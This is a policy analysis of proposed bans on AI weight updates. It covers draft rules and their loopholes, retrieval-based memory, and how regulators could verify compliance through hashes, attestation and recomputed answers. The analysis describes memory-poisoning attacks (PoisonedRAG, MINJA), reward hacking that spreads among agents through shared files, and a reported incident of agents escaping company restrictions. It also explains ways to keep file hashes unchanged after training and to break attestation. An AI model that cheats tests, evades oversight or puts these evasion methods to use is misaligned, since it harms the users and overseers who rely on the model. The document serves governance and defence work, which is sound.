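A server normally caches the intermediate results that a model computes as it reads text. A developer can also tune these cached numbers by asking the model questions about a customer's documents and using gradient descent to adjust the cache until the answers improve. None of the model's weights change. The server then loads the tuned cache at the start of each conversation, in place of the documents.

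None of the three drafts covers this case, although gradient descent has produced a lasting change in the model's answers. A developer could use this gap to get around the ban. Extending the definition to all stored numbers that someone has tuned would close the gap and still leave out retrieval-based memory, which stores text.

### Recommenders and monthly releases

Recommender systems, which choose videos, posts and products for people, often retrain on clicks throughout the day because new items keep arriving that yesterday's model wasn't trained on. All three drafts would stop this if the law applied to such systems, and a 30-day delay would make a news feed nearly useless. Few supporters of the ban seem to intend this, so the definition of "advanced" has to exclude recommenders. That will get harder as companies use large language models to decide what people see.

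All the drafts allow a monthly chatbot release trained on users' conversations, as they should. The gate would require a test before each release. Under the delay, a release on 1 December could use conversations only up to 1 November.

| Case | Freeze | Gate | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab, new checkpoint about every two hours | Allowed if numbered | Banned as described | Banned |
| Composer, new checkpoint every five hours after tests | Allowed if numbered | Unclear | Banned |
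| Recommender that learns continuously | Banned if weights change in place | Banned | Banned |
| Personal adapter that learns from each conversation | Banned if weights change in place | Banned in practice | Banned |
| Fast weights that reset after each conversation | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Cache tuned on a customer's documents | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Monthly release trained on chats | Allowed | Allowed after a test | Allowed with older chats |

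The freeze is the worst option because it bans a memory that vanishes after each conversation but allows Tab to change twelve times a day. The gate fits the ban's purpose best, and a delay could supplement it where the evaluation is too quick to leave time for screening accounts.

Both the gate and the delay depend on the phrase "data from use", which a developer could evade by having another model turn users' conversations into new exercises and then training on those. The definition should therefore include data generated from records of use. But it can't include all data derived from a chatbot's output, because the public web now contains so much of it that any new model learns from it. A workable limit is to cover only records that a company or its suppliers collected from a running service, and data generated from those records.

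### Who the rule would cover

Most bills define advanced AI by the number of operations used in training. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, sets it at 10²⁶ and allows a different definition if the Secretary of Energy proposes one and Congress approves it (CongressDocket).

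Either threshold could miss Composer. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × (weights used per token) × (tokens of training data). Moonshot reports 32 billion weights per token and 15.5 trillion tokens for the original Kimi K2, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Even double that is below both thresholds, so whether either one covers Composer would depend on how much training Moonshot and Cursor added.

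Learning from use adds compute slowly. If each five-hour cycle trains a model of that size on 5 billion tokens, each cycle takes about 10²¹ operations. After a year, the model would have been updated about 1,750 times using 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and it might still be under the compute threshold.

A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but somebody has to measure the capability, and the measurement goes out of date as the model learns. The number of users may be a better supplement, because a shared model that learns from a million people can spread a bad habit to all of them, however little it cost to train. A user threshold would need an explicit exception for recommender systems.

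#### Use inside the company

A ban that applied only to public products would leave out the agents that companies run internally, which may be the first to learn continuously. The Sanders and Casar bill covers both internal and external deployment, according to Reason. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Nothing in this account suggests that the agents' weights were changing, so it supports covering internal use more than it supports banning updates.

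Applying the rule to internal use makes it harder to word, because a careless definition would also ban training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and its weights change in response, as they do when an agent learns on the job. The rule has to distinguish the two by whether the model's actions have effects outside the training environment. An agent that practises on copies of the company's software is in training, while one that edits the real software and learns from the result is in service.

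#### Open weights

Moonshot can't control what other companies do with Kimi after they download it, so the duty should fall on whoever changes the weights and offers the result to others, in this case Cursor.

The rule would exempt individuals who tune a model on their own computers. Wilf-Townsend points out that personalised models might run on users' own machines, and that continuous monitoring of individual copies would raise privacy concerns. Enforcing the rule against hobbyists would require such monitoring and prevent little harm to others. The exemption shouldn't cover a vendor that moves its updating software onto customers' machines to avoid the law.

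### Urgent repairs

Training is one of the main ways to correct a model, so a rule that slows down training also slows down corrections. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposes that a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Filters can hide such a capability, but removing it from the model requires changing the weights, so any law against weight updates has to allow such changes.

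An emergency exception may not need to be as broad as developers would ask for. The gate and the delay restrict only training on data from use. If a model starts to give out a dangerous recipe, the developer's staff can write several hundred refusals by hand, train the model on them and release the result the same day. Neither rule covers this repair, so it can be made quickly, but nobody has to test it. Restoring an earlier release should also be legal under all three drafts, although the wording of the freeze could make this clearer.

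An exception becomes important when every earlier version has the same flaw and the best training examples are the conversations in which it appeared. The delay would put those conversations off limits for a month, just when the developer needed them. A narrow exception could set these conditions:

- The developer documents a specific and serious harm, and explains why neither a filter nor an earlier version would stop it.
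- The repair uses only data about that failure.
- The repaired model passes a short test for the failure and for refusals in general.
- The developer notifies the regulator within a day, then completes the full evaluation within 14 days or withdraws the repair.
- Nobody may use the exception more than a few times a year.

Without the last condition, a company that ships every five hours could call each checkpoint a repair.

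An emergency exception wouldn't cover the frequent small corrections that might keep a model safer than occasional large ones. How much that matters depends partly on whether the developer notices what needs correcting. Cursor noticed when Composer stopped editing code, but OpenAI took months to trace the cause of the goblins.

### Would the Sanders and Casar bill reach weight updates?

The most relevant American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban any system that shows one of six "precursor" characteristics. Reason reports that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence.

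One of the six capabilities is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors singled out when they announced the bill.

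The trait closest to weight updates is the ability to modify one's own functions, but the match is poor. Cursor collects the data, computes the update and deploys the result, so Composer doesn't retrain itself. The trait much better describes the model that Jiajun Fan's team allowed to edit its own weights and, arguably, an agent with frozen weights that rewrites its own instructions. It would probably miss the most common kind of learning from use while including some systems that the update ban doesn't cover.

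The bill's pause and approval requirements could affect weight updates more directly. Stan reports that once the pause ended, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and Roll Call describes a final federal approval before public deployment. How the new department applied that approval to updates would matter more to online learning than any of the reported traits. If it treated every changed checkpoint as a new deployment, the government would have to approve each update, and five-hour releases of covered models would end. If it approved a product once and let the company maintain it, the releases could continue.

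The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Congress under Republican control (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a temporary ban on it. A rule against online weight updates would not have the same effect. A laboratory could still use AI to design each new generation of models while keeping all its deployed models frozen, and the rule would cover a chatbot that updates its weights to learn its customers' tastes, even though it isn't designing anything.

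#### Banning precursors instead of outcomes

The legal argument for listing precursors is that people have to know in advance what they may not do. If a law bans AI that could cause a catastrophe, developers have nothing definite to measure, and prosecutors can prove little until the catastrophe has happened. A British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI has this problem. Pinsent Masons reports that it covers systems able to seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. Arms control has tended to use thresholds that are easier to measure. The main guidelines on missile exports, for example, depend on whether a rocket can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

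A list of precursors has this advantage only if each one is clearly defined. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, argues that the bill's list would outlaw AI that leading laboratories are developing now. The sponsors' press release supports this point by stating that existing models can automate research and hack into computers. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Wording such as "could lead to" and "greatly" would leave developers unsure which conduct can bring up to 20 years in prison.

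A weight update is more definite. The weights either changed or they didn't, and the question of who tested the new ones has an answer. But a definite rule can miss the harm it is meant to prevent. The 1994 US assault weapons ban listed particular rifles and features, and manufacturers kept selling similar rifles without those features. An AI company could likewise obey a ban on weight updates while its agents' behaviour changed every day through tuned caches or stored notes.

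### A revised draft

A better version would start from the gate and add definitions for the cases that broke it:

> (1) An operator may not put changed weights into service if data from use influenced the change, unless people outside the training team have evaluated the changed model and a named person has then approved it. (2) "Weights" include adapters, tuned caches and any other stored numbers that an operator or a model has adjusted, by any method, to alter the model's answers. (3) "Data from use" include anything generated from records of use. The newest records must be at least 14 days old at release. (4) "Service" includes real work inside the operator's own company and trials on live users. (5) This rule does not apply to changes that end with a session, last no more than 24 hours and reach no other user. An operator may always restore a version it released lawfully.

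Tab and Composer could continue under this draft only if they were updated much less often. Fast weights that reset would be legal, a tuned cache would need a test if it learned from use, and monthly releases would go ahead much as they do now. The 14-day limit would affect only developers whose evaluation takes less than two weeks.

Clause 4 would stop a company from using live customers to decide whether an update is fit for release, as Trajectory's partner Baseten describes doing. Some problems appear only with real users, so the company could miss them before release. A drafter could permit small trials with people who have agreed to take part.

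The hardest word left to define is "evaluated". OpenAI evaluated its sycophantic update and approved it, so a statute that doesn't specify what the tests must cover would allow the same update.

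## How a frozen model keeps learning through stored memory

The revised draft covers stored numbers that someone has adjusted, but not stored text. An agent could therefore keep notes on its work, search them before each new task and behave differently as the notes accumulate. Engineers call this retrieval-based memory.

### From Monday's mistake to Friday's answer

Suppose a company's accounts team uses an AI agent. On Monday a clerk asks it to add up a supplier's unpaid invoices. The agent queries the invoice system, gets 50 invoices back and reports their total. The clerk replies that the supplier has 83 unpaid invoices and that the system shows only 50 per page. This complaint improves the agent's work on Friday through five steps.

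1. Write. After the task, the software asks the model what it should remember. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, have the model write each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The model might title this one "Check for more pages" and add that the agent should keep requesting pages until the records run out.

2. Index. A small separate network, the encoder, turns the note into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. Suppose this one has two: (0.6, 0.8).

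3. Search. On Friday another clerk asks which customers are more than 60 days late in paying. The encoder turns the request into (0.8, 0.6), and the software compares it with every stored note. For vectors of length 1, the usual measure of similarity is the sum of the products, here 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A note about date formats at (1, 0) scores 0.80, and one about expense claims at (0, 1) scores 0.60.

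4. Insert. The software pastes the best match into the context window, next to the clerk's request.

5. Answer. The model reads both and requests every page before it replies.

The model that answers on Friday is identical to Monday's. If somebody deletes the note, the mistake is likely to come back.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, express the behaviour of such an agent in one formula:

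π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here s is the task, a is an action, M is the memory, and the sum runs over the stored cases c. The term μ is the chance that the search picks a given case, and p is the chance that the language model takes the action after reading that case, which training has already fixed. Suppose the model checks for more pages 90 per cent of the time after reading Monday's note and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If the search finds the note 80 per cent of the time, the model's chance of checking on Friday is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, up from 0.10 without the note. The whole increase comes from M.

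*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) lists four points where this process can fail. The information may be unavailable because nobody wrote the lesson down. It may lose its meaning, for example if the model shortens the note to "be thorough with invoices". The search may select the wrong note, such as the one on date formats. Or the model may read the right note and ignore it. The first three are mostly faults in the surrounding software, which a company can improve as often as it likes without changing the model's weights.

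### How much agents gain

Some systems skip the search and keep one long document of advice, which the model reads before every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this document a playbook. The same frozen model attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and a tally of how often it helped or misled the model.

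New lessons change single entries because rewriting the whole document is risky. When the researchers ran an older method that rewrites everything at each step, one step cut a document from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent that the agent scored without notes.

The table gives the main results for the three systems. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the gains matter more than the absolute scores.

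| System | Task | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook (Zhang and colleagues) | Using simulated apps such as email | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| Searchable lessons (Ouyang and colleagues) | Tasks on websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Same | Tasks on websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Same | Fixing software faults | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
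| Same | Fixing software faults | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Searchable past cases (Zhou and colleagues) | Questions that need web research | GPT-4.1 with o4-mini | 72.2% | 80.4% |

The largest gain, 17 points, came when the agent began the test with a playbook the researchers had already built on practice tasks. It reached 56.1 per cent when it started with an empty one.

The last row should be read more cautiously. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran their agent through the research questions five times. The version without case memory also improved, from 78.7 to 84.5 per cent, and the two versions with memory finished less than a point ahead of it. The store had filled up with cases from a limited set of about 3,000 questions, so later rounds added little new information. Memory helped more on kinds of questions not in the store, adding 4.7 to 9.6 points.

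Learning from stored memory also depends on reliable feedback. When Zhang and colleagues had their agent label items in financial reports without telling it which answers were right, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. Software tasks suit this kind of learning better, because a program crash is reliable feedback that nobody has to supply.

A newer system, described in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also revises its own instructions for taking notes. It reached a higher training accuracy than the playbook method with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. Its stored text ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. Such an agent changes how it learns as well as what it knows while its weights stay fixed.

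### What notes can't replace

None of these experiments compared memory with weight updates on the same model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* made that comparison in most of its tests, using one small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same computing budget for every method.

Updating text instead of weights improved the model quickly, but the gains were unstable. In one test, the model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then to answer biology questions. A method that rewrites the model's instructions after reviewing its errors raised its finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one method left the model at or above its starting score in all three subjects, and it trains the weights while keeping the model's answers close to its earlier ones.

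Another test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia. The instruction-rewriting method learned the new facts better than any other method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports in order, from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether their shares would rise. The text methods got worse at predicting later years, and the rewritten instructions filled up with generic advice about financial analysis. Training the weights while keeping the model's answers close to its earlier ones raised accuracy on future years from roughly chance to about 62 per cent.

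Some of the forgetting may come from how these methods store text. Both text methods in the study keep a single document and edit it repeatedly. A searchable store could have kept the finance notes unchanged during the biology stage and retrieved them afterwards. The share predictions are a harder case for any store, because the useful signal was spread thinly over thousands of reports and no single lesson captured it. Notes work much better for facts and procedures that somebody can put into a sentence than for judgement that builds up from many weak examples.

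### The dilemma

These results are a problem for defenders of the ban, because it prevents unevaluated changes in behaviour only to the extent that it also withholds improvements from users. Suppose unrestricted learning from use would raise an agent's success rate by 20 points. If notes alone can raise it by 15, a ban on weight updates deprives users of only 5 points, but the changes in behaviour behind the other 15 still reach them without an evaluation. If notes can raise it by only 5, the ban prevents far more unevaluated change, but users lose 15 points of improvement.

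Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader argument of this kind about rules that focus on models. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from training the base model, such as more computing time for each answer, better surrounding software or access to restricted data. A developer testing a model before release can't anticipate all of these improvements. They are also cheap compared with training, and anyone can copy a good design for the surrounding software once it is published. Qiu cites a related result, in which a small model with a large searchable store outperformed a bigger model without one, although both had used the same training compute. A law that identifies advanced AI by its training compute would not distinguish between the two.

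Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would have to obey such rules, but they want to add to model-level rules rather than drop them. They also expect elaborate software to gain more from better models, which would make the ban less effective with each generation. The evidence on memory is mixed. In tests on websites and software faults by Ouyang and colleagues, the stronger Gemini model gained slightly less from its notes than the weaker one in both cases.

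The dilemma holds only if learning stored in text is no safer than the same amount of learning stored in weights. If text is much safer, a ban that moves learning from weights into notes does some good even when the agent learns just as much. Any benefit depends on whether the two kinds of learning really differ and how many of the harms of weight updates remain when learning moves into text.

### When a note acts like a weight change

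*Learning without training*, a 2025 Google Research paper by Dherin, Munn and colleagues, proves that adding text to a model's context has the same effect on its output as a particular change to its weights. At first, this makes the two seem equivalent.

The theorem concerns a block, the repeating unit of most language models. A block first runs an attention layer, which mixes information from the context into the token that the model is working on. It then passes the result to an ordinary network, whose first layer multiplies it by a grid of weights, W. Let a be the output of the attention layer when the context lacks Monday's note, and a′ its output when the note is there. The block gives the same answer without the note if W changes by

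ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the changed weights by a gives Wa + W(a′ − a)(aᵀa)/‖a‖². Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², this simplifies to Wa′, which is what the layer would have computed with the note. The change to the weights is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it has rank one, the same form as the smallest possible adapter.

In general, though, no single change to the weights reproduces a note's effect for every question, or even for every token of one answer. Suppose a layer has a single weight, W = 0.5, and the note raises the attention output from 2 to 3. The layer's result rises from 1 to 1.5. The formula gives ΔW = 0.5 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.25, and the new weight of 0.75 does turn 2 into 1.5. For a different question, the note might raise the attention output from 4 to 5. The correct result is then 2.5, but a weight of 0.75 turns 4 into 3, so this question needs a change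 of 0.125 instead.

The theorem needs few assumptions. The block must consist of a layer that can read context followed by an ordinary layer of weights, and a must not be zero. Many weight changes would work, and the formula gives the smallest. The simple version leaves out skip connections, which real models use to carry a signal around a layer. A longer version covers them by also changing a vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer model trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also found a change of rank one, and suggested that later work study models trained on language.

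#### What follows for a legal line

The theorem would not help a prosecutor show that a company with a memory feature has been updating weights, because no computer ever calculates or stores ΔW. ΔW only describes the note's effect, which ends when the note leaves the context. The theorem also applies to any other text in the context, including the operator's instructions and the earlier part of the user's question, so a court that counted ΔW as a weight update would have to treat ordinary chatbot use as an illegal update.

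A company could make a stronger argument by using the theorem the other way round, to claim that the ban draws an arbitrary line between weight changes and notes that have the same effect. For any one question, some weight change does exactly what a note does, so a drafter can't defend the line by claiming that text affects behaviour less. The drafter has to point to practical differences instead: people can read a note, delete it, and control which users' questions it accompanies.

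Dherin and colleagues also tried to turn a context into a permanent patch by fitting a single weight change to as many as 100 sample questions. With this patch, a one-layer model came close to the right answers on new questions too. If a company made a patch from customers' notes and stored it, the revised draft would cover the patch, because it would be a set of stored numbers that somebody had adjusted.

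### The same harms in text

#### Poisoned notes

An attacker can poison a memory store without waiting for anyone to train a model. PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, targets systems that search large collections of documents. The attacker adds a text to the collection. One part resembles a question a victim is likely to ask, so the search finds it, and the other steers the model to the attacker's answer. MINJA, from 2025, works even if the attacker can't add documents. The attacker talks to an agent like any other user and leads it into saving a record of bad reasoning, which the search retrieves when someone else asks a similar question.

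A large store offers little protection against planted notes. If the software passes on only the four closest notes, four planted ones can displace a million genuine ones for the question they target. They take effect as soon as the software indexes them. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE* that an answer based on a poisoned index can look more trustworthy than an unsupported one because it comes with a citation.

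Average scores can hide all this. Zhang and colleagues added harmful lessons to their agent's playbook and found that it still did better than it had without notes, unless every update was adversarial. This suggests that the agent can tolerate careless errors, but not that it can withstand a targeted lie, such as a false bank account number for one supplier.

#### Drift without an attacker

A model's behavior can also drift when it learns through stored memory instead of weight updates. The self-evolving agents that became easier to attack as they saved experience were relying on memory. CodeBot's refusals could weaken in the same way if it kept a note that people who object to a refusal usually turn out to be professionals.

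Many memory systems also have no reliable way to tell a good lesson from a bad one. In the design by Ouyang and colleagues, a language model judges whether each task succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. It was right 72.7 per cent of the time on a set of shopping tasks, and the remaining experiences entered the process with the wrong label. The agent's success rate barely fell when the researchers simulated judges that were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But they measured success at shopping, and a wrong lesson about safety might do more damage than one about search filters.

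#### Habits that pass between agents

The best evidence that bad habits can spread while weights stay fixed comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all built on released models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass only by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

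Agents based on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then gave them a shared file showing their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, over five rounds. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats reached 30 per cent after three rounds of exposure. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Agents near a cheater may differ in other ways, so that comparison alone could mislead,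 but the same effect appeared in the team experiments, which changed only the contents of the file.

The habit did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise in a real company.

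An evaluator who tested this OpenAI model alone would have found a cheating rate of 7 per cent, using the same weights the model had in the teams. Freezing the weights, as the ban requires, keeps that result accurate for a lone agent but gives a regulator little information about how the same agent behaves in a group.

### The case for learning in text

Supporters of the ban can reply that these harms are easier to find and undo in text than in weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's comparison between deleting a document and repairing weights supports this. Zhang and colleagues also support it, noting that an operator can remove particular entries from a playbook when privacy law requires it or an expert finds a mistake.

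With the weights frozen, an investigator can also rerun Friday's request many times, with and without Monday's note, and compare the results. Qiu defines the value of a piece of context in roughly this way, as the expected usefulness of the full context minus the expected usefulness with that piece removed or replaced. In the invoice example, the agent checks for more pages in 90 per cent of the runs with the note and 10 per cent of those without it, so the investigator knows what the note did. The investigator could not make this comparison if the correction had been absorbed into the weights. But the method requires a company to record which notes went into which answer.

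Some of Vaid's results also favour text. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first problem had come with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Passing experience through a short summary removed most of the bad habit, though it would presumably remove some good habits too.

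Operators should delete bad entries rather than just mark them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the memory file with the verdicts attached. Of the 172 agents who read them, 59 cheated anyway. Warnings worked better, at least before a cheat had been accepted into the file. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one honest agent's warning, and 2 after a second warning.

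#### Stores too large to read

The argument weakens once there is too much stored memory for anyone to read. A playbook of 86,000 tokens is about 65,000 words, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon. But if a million customers each had a store of only 1,500 tokens, the stores would together hold about 1.1 billion words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 75,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work, and the notes would change every day. Many would also contain private information that a reviewer should not read.

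Other models could read the stored notes. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but it was checking for a known problem. A false bank account number looks like any other, and notes that are harmless individually can together produce bad advice. Large stores are therefore easier to search after something has gone wrong than to confirm as safe in advance. They are still better than weights, which investigators can't reliably search or confirm as safe.

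#### Memories that aren't text

A company could also store memories in a form that nobody can read, such as the tuned caches in the revised draft. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested such a cache, along with a method that adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them, and neither helped the model much with new tasks. For now, a company gives up little by storing memories as text. The tests used one small model, so this may change.

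A server could also save the numbers a model computes partway through a conversation and reload them a week later. Nobody can read these numbers, and the revised draft doesn't cover them because nobody has adjusted them. It would deal with this if it let a company keep such numbers only when the company also keeps the text from which a frozen model can recompute them.

The revised draft is also too broad. Read literally, its second clause covers the tally beside each playbook entry, which goes up when the entry proves useful. The clause should exempt simple counts, along with vectors that a frozen encoder can recompute from readable text.

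One version of Memento is harder to judge. The language model stays frozen, but a small network keeps learning in service, using gradient descent after each finished task to improve its choice of which past cases to retrieve. People can read every case it retrieves but not its reasons for choosing it, and these choices have a good deal of influence over what the model does. The revised draft would require a test before each update, which seems right. Little accuracy would be lost, because after five rounds the learned search was only 0.6 points more accurate than ordinary similarity search.

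### Extending the ban to memory

A regulator who takes seriously the harms that stored text can cause might apply the same rule to memory, so that no text stored from use could influence an answer until people outside the training team had evaluated it and a named person had approved it. This would be consistent, but it would ban most of what people now mean by an assistant that remembers them. ChatGPT couldn't use a note that a customer is allergic to nuts until the note had passed an evaluation, and the customer might already have cooked dinner by then. The accounts agent would repeat Monday's mistake for at least two weeks.

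The scope of the wider rule would also be hard to limit. An agent that searches its own sent emails has a memory, whether or not its maker sells a memory feature. So does a coding agent that leaves a comment in a program and reads it a week later. Any document that an agent writes and may later read can preserve a lesson, so banning memory comes close to banning agents that write things down. People could also get around the ban by keeping a file of notes and pasting it into each conversation.

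Exempting text that people wrote themselves would keep the rule from restricting ordinary reference documents. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a supplier's return policy, which changes often and should be looked up by an assistant. It would be unreasonable to make a shop wait two weeks before its assistant could quote the current policy.

A narrower extension looks more defensible. It would cover only text that a system wrote from one customer's use and that then reaches other customers:

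> (6) An operator may not take stored text that a model wrote based on one customer's use and give it to another customer's system, unless people outside the training team have evaluated the model with that text and a named person has approved it.

This clause would still allow the nut allergy, the invoice note and the coding agent's comments. It would prevent a MINJA attacker from reaching another company's agents through a shared store without a check. A vendor could still offer all its customers a common playbook, because a single document can go through the same release process as a checkpoint, and testers can also read it. But because the clause applies only between customers, it would do nothing about cheating that spreads among one company's agents, which is the text-based harm with the best experimental evidence.

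## Checking whether a developer complies

A developer could break any of the three draft rules without its customers noticing, because they reach a changed model through the same website as the old one. An inspector has to confirm that the weights in use are the ones evaluators tested, and that the developer hasn't loaded anything else it has trained, such as an adapter or a tuned cache, alongside them. The hardest part is tracing the training data. Under the gate and the delay, the inspector needs to know where the data came from, and under the delay, also when the developer collected it.

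### Hashes, and a file that never changes

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. If evaluators publish the hash of the checkpoint they tested, an inspector can compute the hash of the developer's copy in minutes and compare the two. Publishing the hash doesn't reveal anything about the weights.

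A hash identifies a file on a disk, but the developer may be serving a different model. It could keep the evaluated file for inspectors and load another, or load the evaluated file with an adapter, which is stored in a separate file and so leaves the original hash unchanged.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model so that its released file can still be recovered bit for bit. The method uses the rounding in low-precision files. In a 4-bit file, each weight is one of 16 codes, and a shared scale converts the code into a number. Suppose the codes are evenly spaced and the scale is 0.1. Code 3 then stands for 0.3, and rounding turns anything between 0.25 and 0.35 into code 3. The method trains the weights but keeps each one inside the interval that rounds to its original code. A weight might move from 0.30 to 0.33, which affects the model's answers,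 but it still rounds to code 3. The difference of 0.03 is stored in a separate file, and the developer can undo the update by subtracting it.

With their constrained weights kept within these intervals, published 4-bit versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models learned between 83 and 99 per cent of a set of real facts. In the largest test, on a model with 27 billion weights, all 24 billion of the constrained weights rounded back to their original codes. The updated model can still behave differently from the released one. In one series of six updates, its score on a test of common sense fell by 13.7 points, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that an evaluation of the released model also holds for the updated one.

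The hash of the released file would therefore match throughout, and so would a hash computed after rounding the weights in the server's memory back to 4 bits. An inspector has to hash the numbers the server uses, at full precision, along with every file loaded beside them. Liu and colleagues have a legitimate use of the method in mind, in which a developer could give each update its own hash and test record, and remove it exactly if it turned out badly.

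### Attestation

An attestation ties a hash to a running machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current chips encrypt a program's memory and sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Anyone can trace the signature to the manufacturer. If that software accepts only weights with the evaluated model's hash, a valid signature shows that the server started with that model. The signature covers only the launch, so the inspector also has to read the program and confirm that it can't change the weights later.

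Confidential computing slows inference only slightly. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's H100 chips, and *From Models to Services* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 per cent for most queries. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service already combines attestation with published software images. But a customer can't turn on confidential computing or check the signature unless the provider allows it, so a law would have to require providers to allow both.

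A more serious problem is that the owner of a machine can attack it. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The attack broke the protections of the latest Intel and AMD processors and, through them, the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. A company that owns its data centre can easily open a server to do this, while an outside hacker would struggle to get into the building. Attestation is better evidence when the developer rents its machines from a cloud company with no reason to help it cheat.

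### Recomputing answers

An inspector who has the evaluated weights can also regenerate a sample of the developer's answers and check whether they match. This is difficult because computers running the same weights can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In one test, Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input, even though it always picked the most likely next token.

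*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each answer strays from what the inspector would have produced. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If an honest developer and the inspector start from the same random seed, they add identical noise, so their totals differ only because of rounding. Suppose the inspector's two highest totals are 5.21 and 5.20. An honest developer could easily have picked the second token, for a divergence of 0.01. A token with a total of 3.20 would have a divergence of 2.01, which rounding would rarely explain. The inspector averages these divergences over many tokens.

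With the same weights and seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The test separated a model from its 4-bit version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing intermediate results at lower precision, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. If the developer also saved a compressed record of the model's internal activity, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, since the inspector's computer can process the finished answer in one pass.

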